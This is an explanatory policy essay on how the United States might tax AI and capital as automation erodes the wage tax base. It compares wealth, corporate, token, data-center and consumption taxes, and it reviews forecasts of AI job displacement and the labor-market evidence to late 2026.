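A wealth tax would apply to everything a person owns, including the original investment. Saez and Zucman estimated in 2021 that Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on fortunes above $50 million would raise about $3 trillion over ten years, close to 1 percent of GDP. It is the only single reform discussed here that would raise an amount close to the revenue losses RAND estimates. Its revenue is also the least certain, because rich people would have strong reasons to hide or undervalue assets, and courts might strike the tax down. The Constitution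 requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a wealth tax, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether a wealth tax counts as direct. Liscow prefers higher income and corporate tax rates and an end to stepped-up basis because these don't depend on an untested legal theory.

### Investment and growth

Economists have long worried that taxing capital income discourages people from saving and companies from investing. Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, describe influential theoretical work from the 1970s and 1980s in which economists concluded that governments shouldn't tax capital income at all. Michel similarly argues that taxing the ordinary return to capital taxes saved wages a second time.

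Suppose two workers each have $1,000 left after tax. One spends it now, and the other invests it at 5 percent for 20 years. The investment grows to $2,653 if the returns are untaxed, or $2,088 if the government takes a quarter of each year's return. The tax leaves the saver with 21 percent less to spend because of the decision to wait.

That reasoning doesn't rule out taxing an AI monopoly's profits. Michel says that a tax system neutral toward saving would exempt the ordinary return and tax anything above it at the same rate as wages. Gordon and Patel could accept most of that for AI profits. A higher corporate rate combined with expensing comes fairly close to that system. Wamhoff and colleagues, who also discuss slowing the deductions for machines, would raise the tax on ordinary investment too, so the objection applies more strongly to their version.

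Later theory has also weakened the case for taxing only labor. Bastani and Waldenström report that if the government taxes labor more than capital, people may invest too little in education, companies may automate too much, and owners may relabel their pay as profit.

The best US evidence comes from the 2017 tax law, which cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent and introduced full expensing for equipment. Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick (2024) estimated that corporate investment rose by about 11 percent as a result, much too little for the tax cut to pay for itself. They also concluded that faster deductions produced more investment per dollar of lost revenue than the rate cut did. Raising the rate while keeping expensing should therefore reduce investment less than ending expensing to raise the same revenue.

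To support its warning about research, ITIF cites a study by Mulligan and colleagues which found that lower corporate taxes made US innovation more productive. Higher taxes on capital income would probably have only a modest effect on research spending if companies can still deduct that spending immediately. The effect on founders and investors is harder to dismiss, because they accept many failures in the hope of one very large gain. The prospect of a profit that later looks like a windfall may have persuaded them to take the risk.

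Tax Foundation simulated tax increases large enough to close the deficit before interest payments, and found that they raised less revenue over time as the economy slowed and people avoided the taxes. Replacing the revenue losses RAND estimates would take less money, but the result is still evidence against treating the ten-year estimates as permanent. The projection in which debt falls to 81 percent of GDP also does not account for a higher tax slowing growth.

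### Moving abroad

Dynan and colleagues warn that the United States would collect less revenue and lose more growth if it raised taxes on capital without agreement from other countries. Wamhoff and colleagues favor taxing US companies' offshore profits when foreign governments tax them too lightly, as bills by Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Bernie Sanders would do.

Taxes on shareholders are harder than the corporate tax to escape by moving a company abroad. An American who owns shares in an AI company owes US tax on a gain whether the company is based in Texas or Singapore, and the United States taxes its citizens even if they live abroad. But shareholder taxes miss the gains of foreign owners, retirement accounts and endowments, which together hold most of the stock. The corporate tax reaches profits before they go to any of these owners. Wamhoff and colleagues therefore treat it as a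 backup for personal income tax reforms that might fail in court or be hard to administer.

### Who bears the corporate tax

Companies pay the corporate tax, but its cost falls on shareholders, workers or customers. Michel argues that workers end up bearing it through lower wages.

CBO and Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation have usually assigned workers about a quarter of the corporate tax in their long-run analyses. Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch (2018) studied thousands of changes in local business tax rates in Germany and estimated that workers bore about half. The German figure may be too high for a US federal tax, since a company can leave a town more easily than a country.

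Raising the corporate rate to 28 percent would bring in about $98 billion a year. If workers bore a quarter to a half of that, it would cost them an average of roughly $145 to $290 each. Raising the same amount through payroll taxes would cost them about $575 each, on Michel's own assumption that workers bear almost all of payroll taxes. The lower wages caused by the corporate tax would also reduce the gain to the budget. For every $100 of extra corporate tax, wages would be $25 to $50 lower, and the government would lose about $7 to $14 in labor taxes.

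The workers' share could change as AI improves. Michel's argument holds only while machines make workers more productive. If AI does the whole job instead, a tax that slows investment could protect wages. Brian Albrecht, an economist whom Michel cites, takes the opposite view. He thinks taxing capital is counterproductive when machines can easily replace people, especially if capital can move abroad. His warning is strongest where investment and the tax revenue from it would leave the country. It is weaker for profits that depend on American customers. It is also weaker in RAND's scenarios without new jobs, where more investment in AI would do little for the pay of displaced workers.

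## Taxing AI itself or taxing consumption

A general tax on capital income would treat gains from AI the same way as gains from an apartment building. Two other groups agree that wages will weaken as a tax base but propose different replacements. Several members of Congress and some technology executives would tax AI itself, meaning its use, its equipment or the companies that sell it. Korinek and Lockwood, like the Tax Foundation, would rather tax consumption. Gordon and Patel complain that the debate turned to which tax to use before lawmakers had decided what they wanted a tax to do. Their complaint is fair, because a tax may save very few jobs even if it raises a lot of money.

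### The proposals

Ramzanali's October 2026 catalog lists 34 ways to tax AI, ten of them aimed at data centers, without recommending one over the others. Patel and Mathur reviewed the field the same month in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence*. The table shows the main kinds of AI tax.

| Tax | What the government would charge for | Who would pay | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Text or data that a model processes or produces | AI companies and business users | Reps. Casar, Foushee and Jacobs; Sen. Kelly; Bill Gates |
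| Computing-power tax | Chips, servers or processing time | Data center operators, chip importers | – |
| Data-center tax | Electricity, water, emissions or the building itself | Data center owners, operators and investors | Sens. Wyden and Warren |
| Robot tax | Machines that replace workers | Employers | Bill Gates |
| Windfall profits tax | Profit above a normal return | AI companies | Sen. Kelly |
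| Public stake | Shares in the company | AI companies and their shareholders | Sen. Sanders |

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill that Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in the U.S. Congress on 6 August 2026, includes a token tax. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a large AI company would owe 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, whichever was greater. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. The money would pay for a new federal agency that creates jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

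At those starting rates, the token charge is larger only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. That could happen when a company includes free AI in a search engine or word processor, so the token charge is mainly a backstop.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced on 24 September, would tax digital advertising revenue, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), the fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, repaid over time. It would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's old wage for 26 weeks, which is $22,500 for a $60,000 worker. If AI displaced 1.1 million such workers a year, their benefits would cost about $25 billion annually, most of the initial $30 billion. Kelly had earlier floated charges for large-scale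 use of power, water and land, according to his office's *Kelly Releases AI for America*, but they are not among the bill's three taxes.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to hand over half their stock. A seven-member board would vote the shares and could never sell them. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI, so that the tax fell only on the AI part. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* structures the transfer as an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity," presumably to avoid paying owners the fair price that nationalization would require. Companies would very likely challenge that in court.

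Sanders estimates that the fund would at first pay each person about $1,000 a year out of the companies' dividends, or roughly $340 billion in total. Since the fund would own half the shares, the companies would have to pay out $680 billion, nearly a third of the taxable profit of all US corporations in fiscal 2025. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit yet. The bill's supporters compare the fund with Alaska's oil fund, which holds more than $89 billion and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. Alaska's fund holds about $120,000 per resident. To pay $1,000 a year at the bill's maximum annual payout of 5 percent, Sanders's fund would need $20,000 per American, or $6.8 trillion.

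In LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, legal scholars whose equity tax proposal predates Sanders's say they want to raise money and also give the public a voice inside the largest AI firms.

Senator Ron Wyden would limit tax benefits for new data centers and add an excise tax to help the workers and communities most affected. Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use.

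Some in the industry say they would accept new taxes, usually without naming a rate. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, did name one, saying the company would pay a 10 percent token tax. CFO Dive reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to explore "taxes related to automated labor," and the company has also suggested a public wealth fund. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that if displacement proved large and permanent, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could finance a universal basic income. President Trump has talked about AI companies giving "pieces" to the public.

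No federal tax on AI had become law by early December 2026. Neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had a co-sponsor in late September, and all three bills lapse when this Congress ends in January. Voters may support such taxes more than Congress does, since Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64 percent of battleground-state voters supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. State and local governments already collect a few of the taxes on the Vanderbilt list. Chicago taxes cloud computing, and Maryland taxes large companies' digital advertising revenue.

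### What a token tax would raise

In RAND's 10 percent case, AI sales would be up to $1.4 trillion a year under monopoly pricing, or about $140 billion if AI were priced at cost and cost a tenth as much as the workers. A 3 percent revenue tax would raise about $42 billion under monopoly pricing and $4 billion under at-cost pricing. To replace $350 billion in lost labor taxes, Congress would need a rate of 25 percent under monopoly pricing or 250 percent under at-cost pricing.

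With $42 billion, the jobs program could employ only about 650,000 people at $60,000 each, or 4 percent of the 17 million workers in RAND's 10 percent case, even if it spent nothing on materials. The automatic increase in rates would help if unemployment rose. But if displaced lawyers and analysts took ordinary jobs, federal revenue could fall sharply while unemployment stayed under 5 percent, and the rates wouldn't rise.

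Serena Booth, a computer scientist whom Rep. Greg Casar's office quotes in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), treats the uncertain revenue as an advantage because the tax will cost the industry little if AI doesn't replace many workers. That holds only if revenue from AI stays small. A company that sold a lot of AI that made workers more productive without displacing anyone would still owe the tax.

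A better argument for taxing sales is that the corporate income tax currently collects little or nothing from major AI companies. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so owe no federal corporate income tax. Ramzanali also cites ITEP's figures for the effective federal tax rates of large, profitable technology companies, which are 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon. Under the Casar bill, a company with $50 billion in AI sales and no profit would owe $1.5 billion. However, economists generally prefer to tax companies only once they make a profit.

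### What a token tax would do for jobs

In *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, published in Chicago Booth Review in September 2026, the economist Raghuram Rajan argues for a token tax to protect employment. He reasons from employers' incentives, chiefly that they owe Social Security tax on workers but not on AI, and does not use an economic model. Rajan would start the token tax low and raise it gradually. He also suggests a credit for training workers. Companies could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker stays employed, perhaps only against the token tax. A company that spent enough on training could avoid the tax altogether.

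As with a payroll tax cut, the effect of an AI tax on jobs depends on how much cheaper the AI system is than the worker. A 10 percent tax would raise the price of a $62,000 system to $68,200, enough to save the job of an employee who costs $64,590. If the system cost $5,000, the tax would have to be nearly 1,200 percent to save the same job.

Supporters and opponents of a modest token tax both tend to exaggerate its effect. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing power would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. But if AI costs a tenth as much as a worker, a 3 percent tax won't stop a company from adopting it or save the worker's job. The tax changes the decision only when AI is barely cheaper than a worker, and then the economy loses little if the company keeps the worker.

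The warning applies more strongly to uses of AI that replace no workers. Rajan imagines someone who wants to sell driftwood furniture but can't afford a web programmer and an accountant. AI could do both jobs and make the business possible, but a high enough tax on AI would keep it from starting. Small firms already use AI less than large ones. In the Census Bureau figures Rajan cites, 20 percent of firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI in May, compared with 37 percent of firms with at least 250.

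### Measuring AI, and moving it abroad

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), and he had the same doubt about tokens. Casar answers in The American Prospect that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers.

AI companies do count tokens, but each company decides what a token is. The same sentence might be 12 tokens in one model and 16 in another, and a company could lower a fixed tax per token by redesigning its system so that each token covers more text. A fixed tax also takes a larger share of the price as prices fall. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10 percent of a $10 price and 1,000 percent of a 10-cent price. A tax set as a percentage of sales, as in the Casar bill, avoids both problems, though a company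 that sells a word processor with AI built in would still have to say how much of the price is for the AI.

Kelly's bill instead measures data volume, which is a poor measure of both the computing involved and the labor displaced. The tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out that the bill puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data. A five-page legal memo is about 15 kilobytes of plain text, so it would count as one or two units even if it replaced $5,000 of a lawyer's time. Ten seconds of high-definition video might count as 600 units without replacing anyone's work.

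Where the government collects the tax determines how easily a company can avoid it. A tax on servers or electricity applies where the machines are, so a company can avoid it by building its next data center in Canada or the Gulf. A token tax can instead apply where the customer is. Lucas Irwin of Oxford, in INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, defines it as a surcharge on model use at the point of sale, so it would cover American customers even if the servers were abroad. Rajan concedes that payments to foreign providers are harder to track but thinks the problem can be solved. One method, already used in countries with a value-added tax, is to require business customers to report their purchases and pay the tax directly.

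Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax because a law firm that runs one on its own computers, for example, buys no tokens. The Casar bill would tax the firm, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Someone would have to determine why the firm cut its staff, the same difficulty that limits Trade Adjustment Assistance.

### Why economists avoid taxing inputs

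Korinek and Lockwood think a token tax on businesses would be a mistake even if tokens could be measured perfectly. They sort common proposals by whether the tax falls on final consumers or on production. They approve of taxes on consumption, such as a tax on a household's AI assistant or on robot deliveries to homes. They oppose taxes on owning robots and on computing power, and compare the latter to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Korinek's unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council is relevant because this advice favors companies that buy a lot of computing power. However, Anthropic had no input into the work, and the reasoning is much older than the company.

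It goes back to a theorem that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Under certain conditions, a government that needs money should never tax one business's purchases from another. Taxing the finished product instead raises the same amount and leaves businesses free to produce it in the cheapest way.

A small supply chain shows why. An AI lab sells $100 of tokens to a legal software company. The software company adds $100 of its own work and sells the result to a law firm for $200. The law firm adds another $200 of work and charges the client $400. The law firm could use human researchers instead of the software, but they would cost $220.

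If Congress puts a 10 percent tax on every sale of AI output and each business passes it on, the lab charges $110. The software company's costs rise to $210, and it charges $231 after adding its own 10 percent tax. The client pays $431, including $31 of tax. Economists call this cascading, because the first $100 of tokens is taxed twice and the second tax is also charged on the $10 from the first.

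| | No tax | Token tax, 10% on each AI sale | Retail tax, 7.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's price if the firm uses AI | $400 | $431 | $431 |
| Client's price if the firm uses researchers | $420 | $420 | $452.55 |
| Cheaper method | AI | Researchers | AI |

With the token tax, the law firm switches to researchers, spending $220 on work that AI could do for $200 before tax, and the government collects no token tax from it. A retail tax of 7.75 percent would also have raised $31, but AI would have remained cheaper. The token tax also gives companies a reason to merge. If the lab bought the software company, only the $200 sale to the law firm would be taxable, and the tax would fall from $31 to $20.

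A value-added tax (VAT) produces the same result as the retail tax but collects the money in stages. Each business charges VAT on its sales and subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases. At 7.75 percent, the lab would send the government $7.75, the software company another $7.75 and the law firm $15.50, for the same total of $31.

Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt business customers from any token tax. But AI displaces workers mostly when businesses use it, so the exemption removes most of the tax base. If 50 million Americans paid $20 a month for a chatbot, a 10 percent tax would raise $1.2 billion a year. Such a token tax can only be a small part of a general consumption tax, which would also cover the law firm's bill to a household.

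### When the rule fails

The $20 of waste in the example assumes that the researchers had other useful work to do. In RAND's scenarios without new jobs they would otherwise be idle, so hiring them costs the economy much less than $220. Assuming $60,000 salaries, the government also collects about $48 in income and payroll tax on their pay, more than the $31 from the token tax. This is the best theoretical argument for taxing AI as an input, and Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem doesn't rule it out, because in their model everyone who wants work at the going wage has it. Cutting payroll tax would encourage the same hiring without making AI more expensive, though Congress would have to cover the lost revenue.

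The theorem also assumes that the government can help the losers through other taxes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) studied robots that replace routine workers who are too far into their careers to switch. They found that a robot tax makes sense only until those workers retire. Costinot and Werning (2023) estimated the best tax on industrial robots at between 1 and 3.7 percent. Neither paper is about language models, but both support a low tax, and the first supports a temporary one, which is close to what Rajan proposes.

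Taxes on harm are another exception. If a data center pollutes the air or strains the local water supply, a tax equal to the damage makes production more efficient. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider taxes as a response to costs that AI shifts onto others, including environmental pressure on local communities. This is a sound reason to tax data centers, but the revenue would be modest. The United States generates somewhat more than 4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Even if data centers used all of it, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise only a little over $40 billion a year.

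Monopoly also violates the theorem's assumptions, but here the violation is a reason not to tax tokens. A monopolist already charges more than AI costs to run, so some businesses that would profit from using AI at cost go without it. A token tax that raised the price further would discourage more of them. Taxing the monopolist's profit is better. Korinek and Lockwood agree, and would tax economic rents, which are returns above what is needed to get someone to supply something. Their examples include monopoly profits in AI and the returns on unimproved land and on datasets that nobody can replicate.

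### What a consumption tax would raise, and from whom

American households spend about $20 trillion a year, roughly 68 percent of GDP. Most VATs exempt some things, such as rent, health care and education. If an American VAT covered half of household spending, each percentage point would raise about $100 billion. Businesses would then have less to pay out as wages and profits, which would reduce revenue from other taxes by around $25 billion and leave a net gain of about $75 billion. To replace the revenue lost in RAND's 10 percent case, which is 1.2 to 1.6 percent of GDP, Congress would need a VAT of about 5 to 6.5 percent. The average standard rate among rich countries is about 19 percent.

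None of the AI taxes listed would raise nearly as much revenue as a VAT, or raise it as reliably. The main objection to a VAT is that it takes a larger share of income from poorer households. A household that takes home $40,000 and spends all of it, half on taxable things, would owe $1,200 under a 6 percent VAT, or 3 percent of its income. A household that takes home $1 million and spends $300,000, half of it on taxable things, would owe $9,000, or 0.9 percent. Someone who has lost a job owes no payroll tax but still has to buy things, so moving from wage taxes to a VAT would raise that person's taxes.

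A rebate of $1,200 a year to each of about 134 million households would leave the $40,000 household no worse off, but it would cost $160 billion, more than a third of the roughly $450 billion the VAT would raise. If the rebate grew in line with the VAT rate, Congress would need a rate of about 7 to 10 percent to cover the same losses, still only about half the average rate abroad.

Korinek and Lockwood mention a more ambitious design, a progressive tax on a person's income minus net savings. An AI investor who earned $1 million and saved $700,000 would pay tax on $300,000. Someone who had no income but borrowed $10 million against unsold shares and spent it would pay tax on $10 million, because borrowing counts as negative saving. This would close a gap in the income tax, which collects nothing from a shareholder who borrows instead of selling. It would also require the government to track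 everyone's saving and borrowing, and no large country has kept such a tax for long. India and Sri Lanka tried versions in the mid-20th century and abandoned them.

### If people stop being the main consumers

Korinek and Lockwood recommend consumption taxes only for a first stage, in which AI displaces workers but people still buy most of what the economy produces. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, the working paper behind their article, they argue that transformative AI may gradually erode human consumption as a tax base too. In the second stage, AI systems would use a growing share of output to build data centers and power plants.

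A hypothetical company that AI runs without employees earns $100 billion a year and puts all of it into new data centers. It pays no wages that could be taxed, and expensing leaves it with no taxable profit. It pays no dividends, so its owners have nothing extra to spend, and a VAT would refund any tax it paid on its equipment. The federal government therefore collects nothing from the company, however fast it grows.

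For this case Korinek and Lockwood would reverse their earlier advice and tax the resources that autonomous AI systems accumulate. A 20 percent tax would take $20 billion from the company in the example. They find that the best rate depends heavily on how willing people are to postpone consumption. Money left in a company that grows 10 percent a year is worth 6.7 times as much after 20 years, so a patient society would tax lightly now and collect more later. But a society that discounted the future at 15 percent a year would value each dollar left to grow for those 20 years at only 41 cents today.

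Korinek and Lockwood present this as a thought experiment. It needs another assumption to leave the government without options, because somebody presumably owns the company's shares, which would be rising in value. The annual tax on unsold gains in Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would collect from the American billionaires among the owners, and nobody would need to decide when an AI system had become autonomous. Korinek and Lockwood also suggest preparing by creating public funds that would buy shares in AI companies, rather than take them as Sanders proposes.

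### Monopoly and at-cost pricing

Different taxes work better in RAND's two pricing cases. The table again uses the $300,000 lawyer, whose job cost the firm $315,789 and brought the government $100,612. It assumes that the AI replacement costs a tenth as much to run and that the lawyer's clients are households. The AI company charges the full $315,789 under monopoly pricing and $31,579 under at-cost pricing, in which case the clients keep the difference.

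| Tax | Monopoly pricing | At-cost pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% tax on AI revenue | $9,500 | $900 |
| 10% tax on computing costs | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| 50% windfall profits tax | $142,100 | $0 |
| Half of after-tax profit, through a public stake | $112,300 | $0 |
| 6% VAT on the clients' spending | $18,900 | $18,900 |

Taxes on profit and ownership could more than replace the lawyer's taxes if AI companies had a monopoly, but would raise nothing if they competed. The figure for the public stake also holds only if the company pays out all its profit. The tax on computing would raise very little, but its revenue is steady because it depends on how much the machines work rather than on the price. That revenue might even grow under at-cost pricing as people found more uses for cheap AI.

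The VAT raises the same amount either way because clients who save money on legal work spend it on something else. This assumes the VAT covers what they buy instead. The government was already collecting this money before AI arrived, so the VAT protects revenue from a change in prices but adds none. VAT revenue also depends on jobs. If the lawyer found no other work and stopped spending the $215,177 of take-home pay, the government could lose up to $12,900 of VAT. Under monopoly pricing, the lawyer's former pay goes to AI owners, who may save much of it. Under at-cost pricing, where windfall taxes fail, it goes to clients, who are more likely to spend it, so a VAT would probably lose less revenue. A general fall in prices would still reduce VAT revenue in dollars.

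Congress could combine a VAT with a tax on profits above the normal return, which is broadly what Korinek and Lockwood suggest. It wouldn't have to predict how AI companies will set prices, because the profits tax would raise nothing if competition kept AI cheap. A token tax would add little to that combination except before AI companies become profitable, or as a temporary way to slow the replacement of people who can't find other work.

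## Whether AI will reduce what workers earn in total

How much revenue Congress would have to replace depends on total labor income, which is the hours people work multiplied by their hourly pay. AI could lower the hours and raise the hourly pay. If AI removed 10 percent of all working hours over 15 years and no other work replaced them, hourly pay would have to grow 0.7 percentage points a year faster for total labor income to end up where it would have been without AI. If AI removed 15 percent of hours, hourly pay would have to grow 1.1 points a year faster.

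### Forecasts of displacement

In the November brief, Wenger and colleagues give the estimate of 10 to 15 percent of hours. A footnote suggests that the figure comes from other research, but the sentence giving it doesn't name a forecaster or a method, so it is unclear who made the estimate or whether it predates the AI models released in 2026. Price and Suresh don't supply a source either, since they assumed that AI would displace 10 percent of workers. For now, the best check is to compare the estimate with forecasts whose origin is known.

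The estimate closest to RAND's comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's economist Joseph Briggs estimated in October that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent. In June, Briggs had described the 9 percent as about 15 million workers over a decade. That is about 0.9 percent of workers a year, close to the 0.7 to 1.0 percent of hours a year in RAND's brief. In August 2025, Briggs and a colleague had estimated 6 to 7 percent, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. Both estimates assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 percent, so the increase doesn't come from a higher forecast of AI's effect on output.

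Goldman's numbers imply that total pay could rise even if displaced workers never worked again. If productivity rose 15 percent and 12 percent of workers left work permanently, the economy would produce about 1 percent more than before. Total pay would also rise about 1 percent if the labor share stayed at 57 percent, but it would fall if the share dropped below about 56.3 percent. Briggs also said in June that displaced workers would move to new positions, in which case output and pay would be higher.

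In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled the years to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic set up in 2026 to study how powerful AI affects society. They divided workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and everyone else, and assumed that AI directly affects only the first group. They assigned no probabilities to their three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme. They also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

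Other widely quoted numbers measure something different. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, cites a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could in theory automate about 57 percent of US work hours, whether or not employers would find it worthwhile. Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* cites an early estimate that AI was saving workers 1.4 percent of their hours. Those workers kept their jobs and used the time for something else.

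| Forecast | What it measures | Size | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | Hours displaced | 10–15% | 15 years |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Workers displaced | up to 9%, plus 3% from slower hiring | about 10 years |
| Korinek, Jones and colleagues, substantial | Fall in cognitive employment | 4% | by 2030 |
| Korinek, Jones and colleagues, extreme | Cognitive workers unemployed | nearly 20% | by 2030 |
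| McKinsey | Hours that technology could automate | 57% | none |

Forecasters have often been wrong to infer that jobs will disappear because machines can do some of their tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said ten years ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists. More than 500 AI imaging products now have federal clearance, yet radiologists are in short supply because reading scans is only part of their job and an aging population needs more scans. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) cites a 2013 estimate by the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who put the chance of computerization at 97 percent or more for a group of occupations that included payroll and tax preparation. Employment in the group grew by 19 percent over the next seven years.

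These cases are good evidence against treating 57 percent of hours as 57 percent of jobs, but weaker evidence about the AI of late 2026, which can carry out long projects instead of single steps. Radiologists kept their jobs because people still had to do the rest of the work. An AI system that could also check the patient's history, judge the urgency and write the report would leave people much less to do.

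### How total pay could hold up

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and Jones's group, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, so workers as a group earn only about 1 percent less. If GDP without AI is set at 100, workers' total earnings are 59.4 instead of 60, and the income of capital owners is about 73 instead of 40.

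Pay changes much more for particular groups of workers than it does in total. Pay in cognitive occupations ends up 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations ends up 34 percent higher. Since cognitive workers earn more and face higher tax rates, labor tax revenue would probably fall a little even though total pay would barely change.

Pay outside the cognitive occupations rises so much because the model treats tasks as complements. When one task becomes cheaper, customers buy more of it, but not enough to keep their spending on it constant. The share of spending that goes to a task is proportional to

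(*c* ÷ *P*)^(1 − *σ*)

where *c* is the cost of the task, *P* is the overall price level and *σ* measures how easily customers switch between tasks. Korinek and his co-authors set *σ* at 0.5. If AI made contract review 90 percent cheaper, clients would order about three times as many reviews, but their spending on them would fall by 68 percent. They would spend the savings on other things, including work that only people can do, and competition for those people would raise their pay.

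How much of the gain reaches workers also depends on how quickly companies can build more machines. In the long run, companies keep adding chips and data centers until the return on them falls back to normal, and the productivity gains go to wages. Until then, the owners of scarce equipment keep a larger share of the gains, so the labor share can fall sharply by 2030 even in a model where AI typically raises wages eventually.

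The paper's weak point is its assumption that people will always have enough tasks that AI can't do. It leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. If robots can also do wiring, a software engineer can't switch to working as an electrician. The paper also leaves out the fall in spending that RAND stresses.

ITIF expects new occupations to absorb displaced workers, as they have before. History supports this expectation, since Tawil notes in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940. But those professions appeared over 78 years. If AI displaced workers within five years, labor income could be lower for a decade or more, even if new professions eventually replaced all the lost work.

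### The evidence up to late 2026

So far, no study has shown that AI has reduced total labor income. The labor share is low, but most of its decline came too early for AI to have caused it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the share for businesses outside farming, which gives a lower figure than the 60 percent that Korinek and his co-authors use. On that measure, it fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 57 percent in the early 2010s, and reached about 54 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI may have contributed to the latest fall, for example by raising technology companies' profits, but the labor share for the whole economy doesn't show how much of the fall is due to AI and how much to other causes of high profits.

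Unemployment data show little effect from AI. *AI and the Labor Market*, a review by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, summarizes most of the main studies. The economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (McCrory also worked on the Anthropic Institute's scenarios) compared the quarter of workers whose occupations are most exposed to AI with the 30 percent whose occupations aren't exposed at all. The gap in unemployment between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Yale Budget Lab, using data through May 2026, also found no clear disruption. It checked whether people were changing occupations faster than usual, which would reveal workers who had lost good jobs and quickly taken worse ones.

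The national unemployment rate can miss people whom employers never hire. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. They attribute the gap to employers not hiring, rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause. Axios, in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

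The trend is a weak basis for blaming AI. If it overstated white-collar job growth by about 220,000 jobs a year, that error alone would produce the whole gap. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies had changed how they worked and many had recently hired too many people. The direct cost to the budget is modest so far. If the 1.5 million missing jobs paid $60,000 each, and none of the people who would have held them worked anywhere else, the government would lose about $21 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of its revenue.

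The best evidence that AI itself is reducing hiring comes from payroll records. In 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. They compared changes within the same firms, which rules out causes that affect a whole firm, such as weak sales, but not causes specific to an occupation, such as earlier overhiring of programmers.

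GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* describes an update with data through June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6 percent since November 2022, and it had grown even in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment can grow while employers hire fewer beginners if they keep or add enough experienced staff. Labor tax revenue would then hold up for some years, because beginners earn less, but it would weaken later if the people who weren't hired never reached senior pay.

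The America First Policy Institute rejects the Stanford interpretation because pay for the youngest software engineers rose faster than pay for older ones, when a fall in demand for young engineers should have lowered their pay. It suggests that young engineers left for better opportunities and employers had to pay more to keep the rest. That is possible, but average pay also rises when a firm stops hiring its lowest-paid beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. A shortage of young workers also fits poorly with the unemployment rate among new graduates, which Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, put at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. However, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found no clear difference in demand between junior and senior positions in exposed occupations, so the dispute is unresolved.

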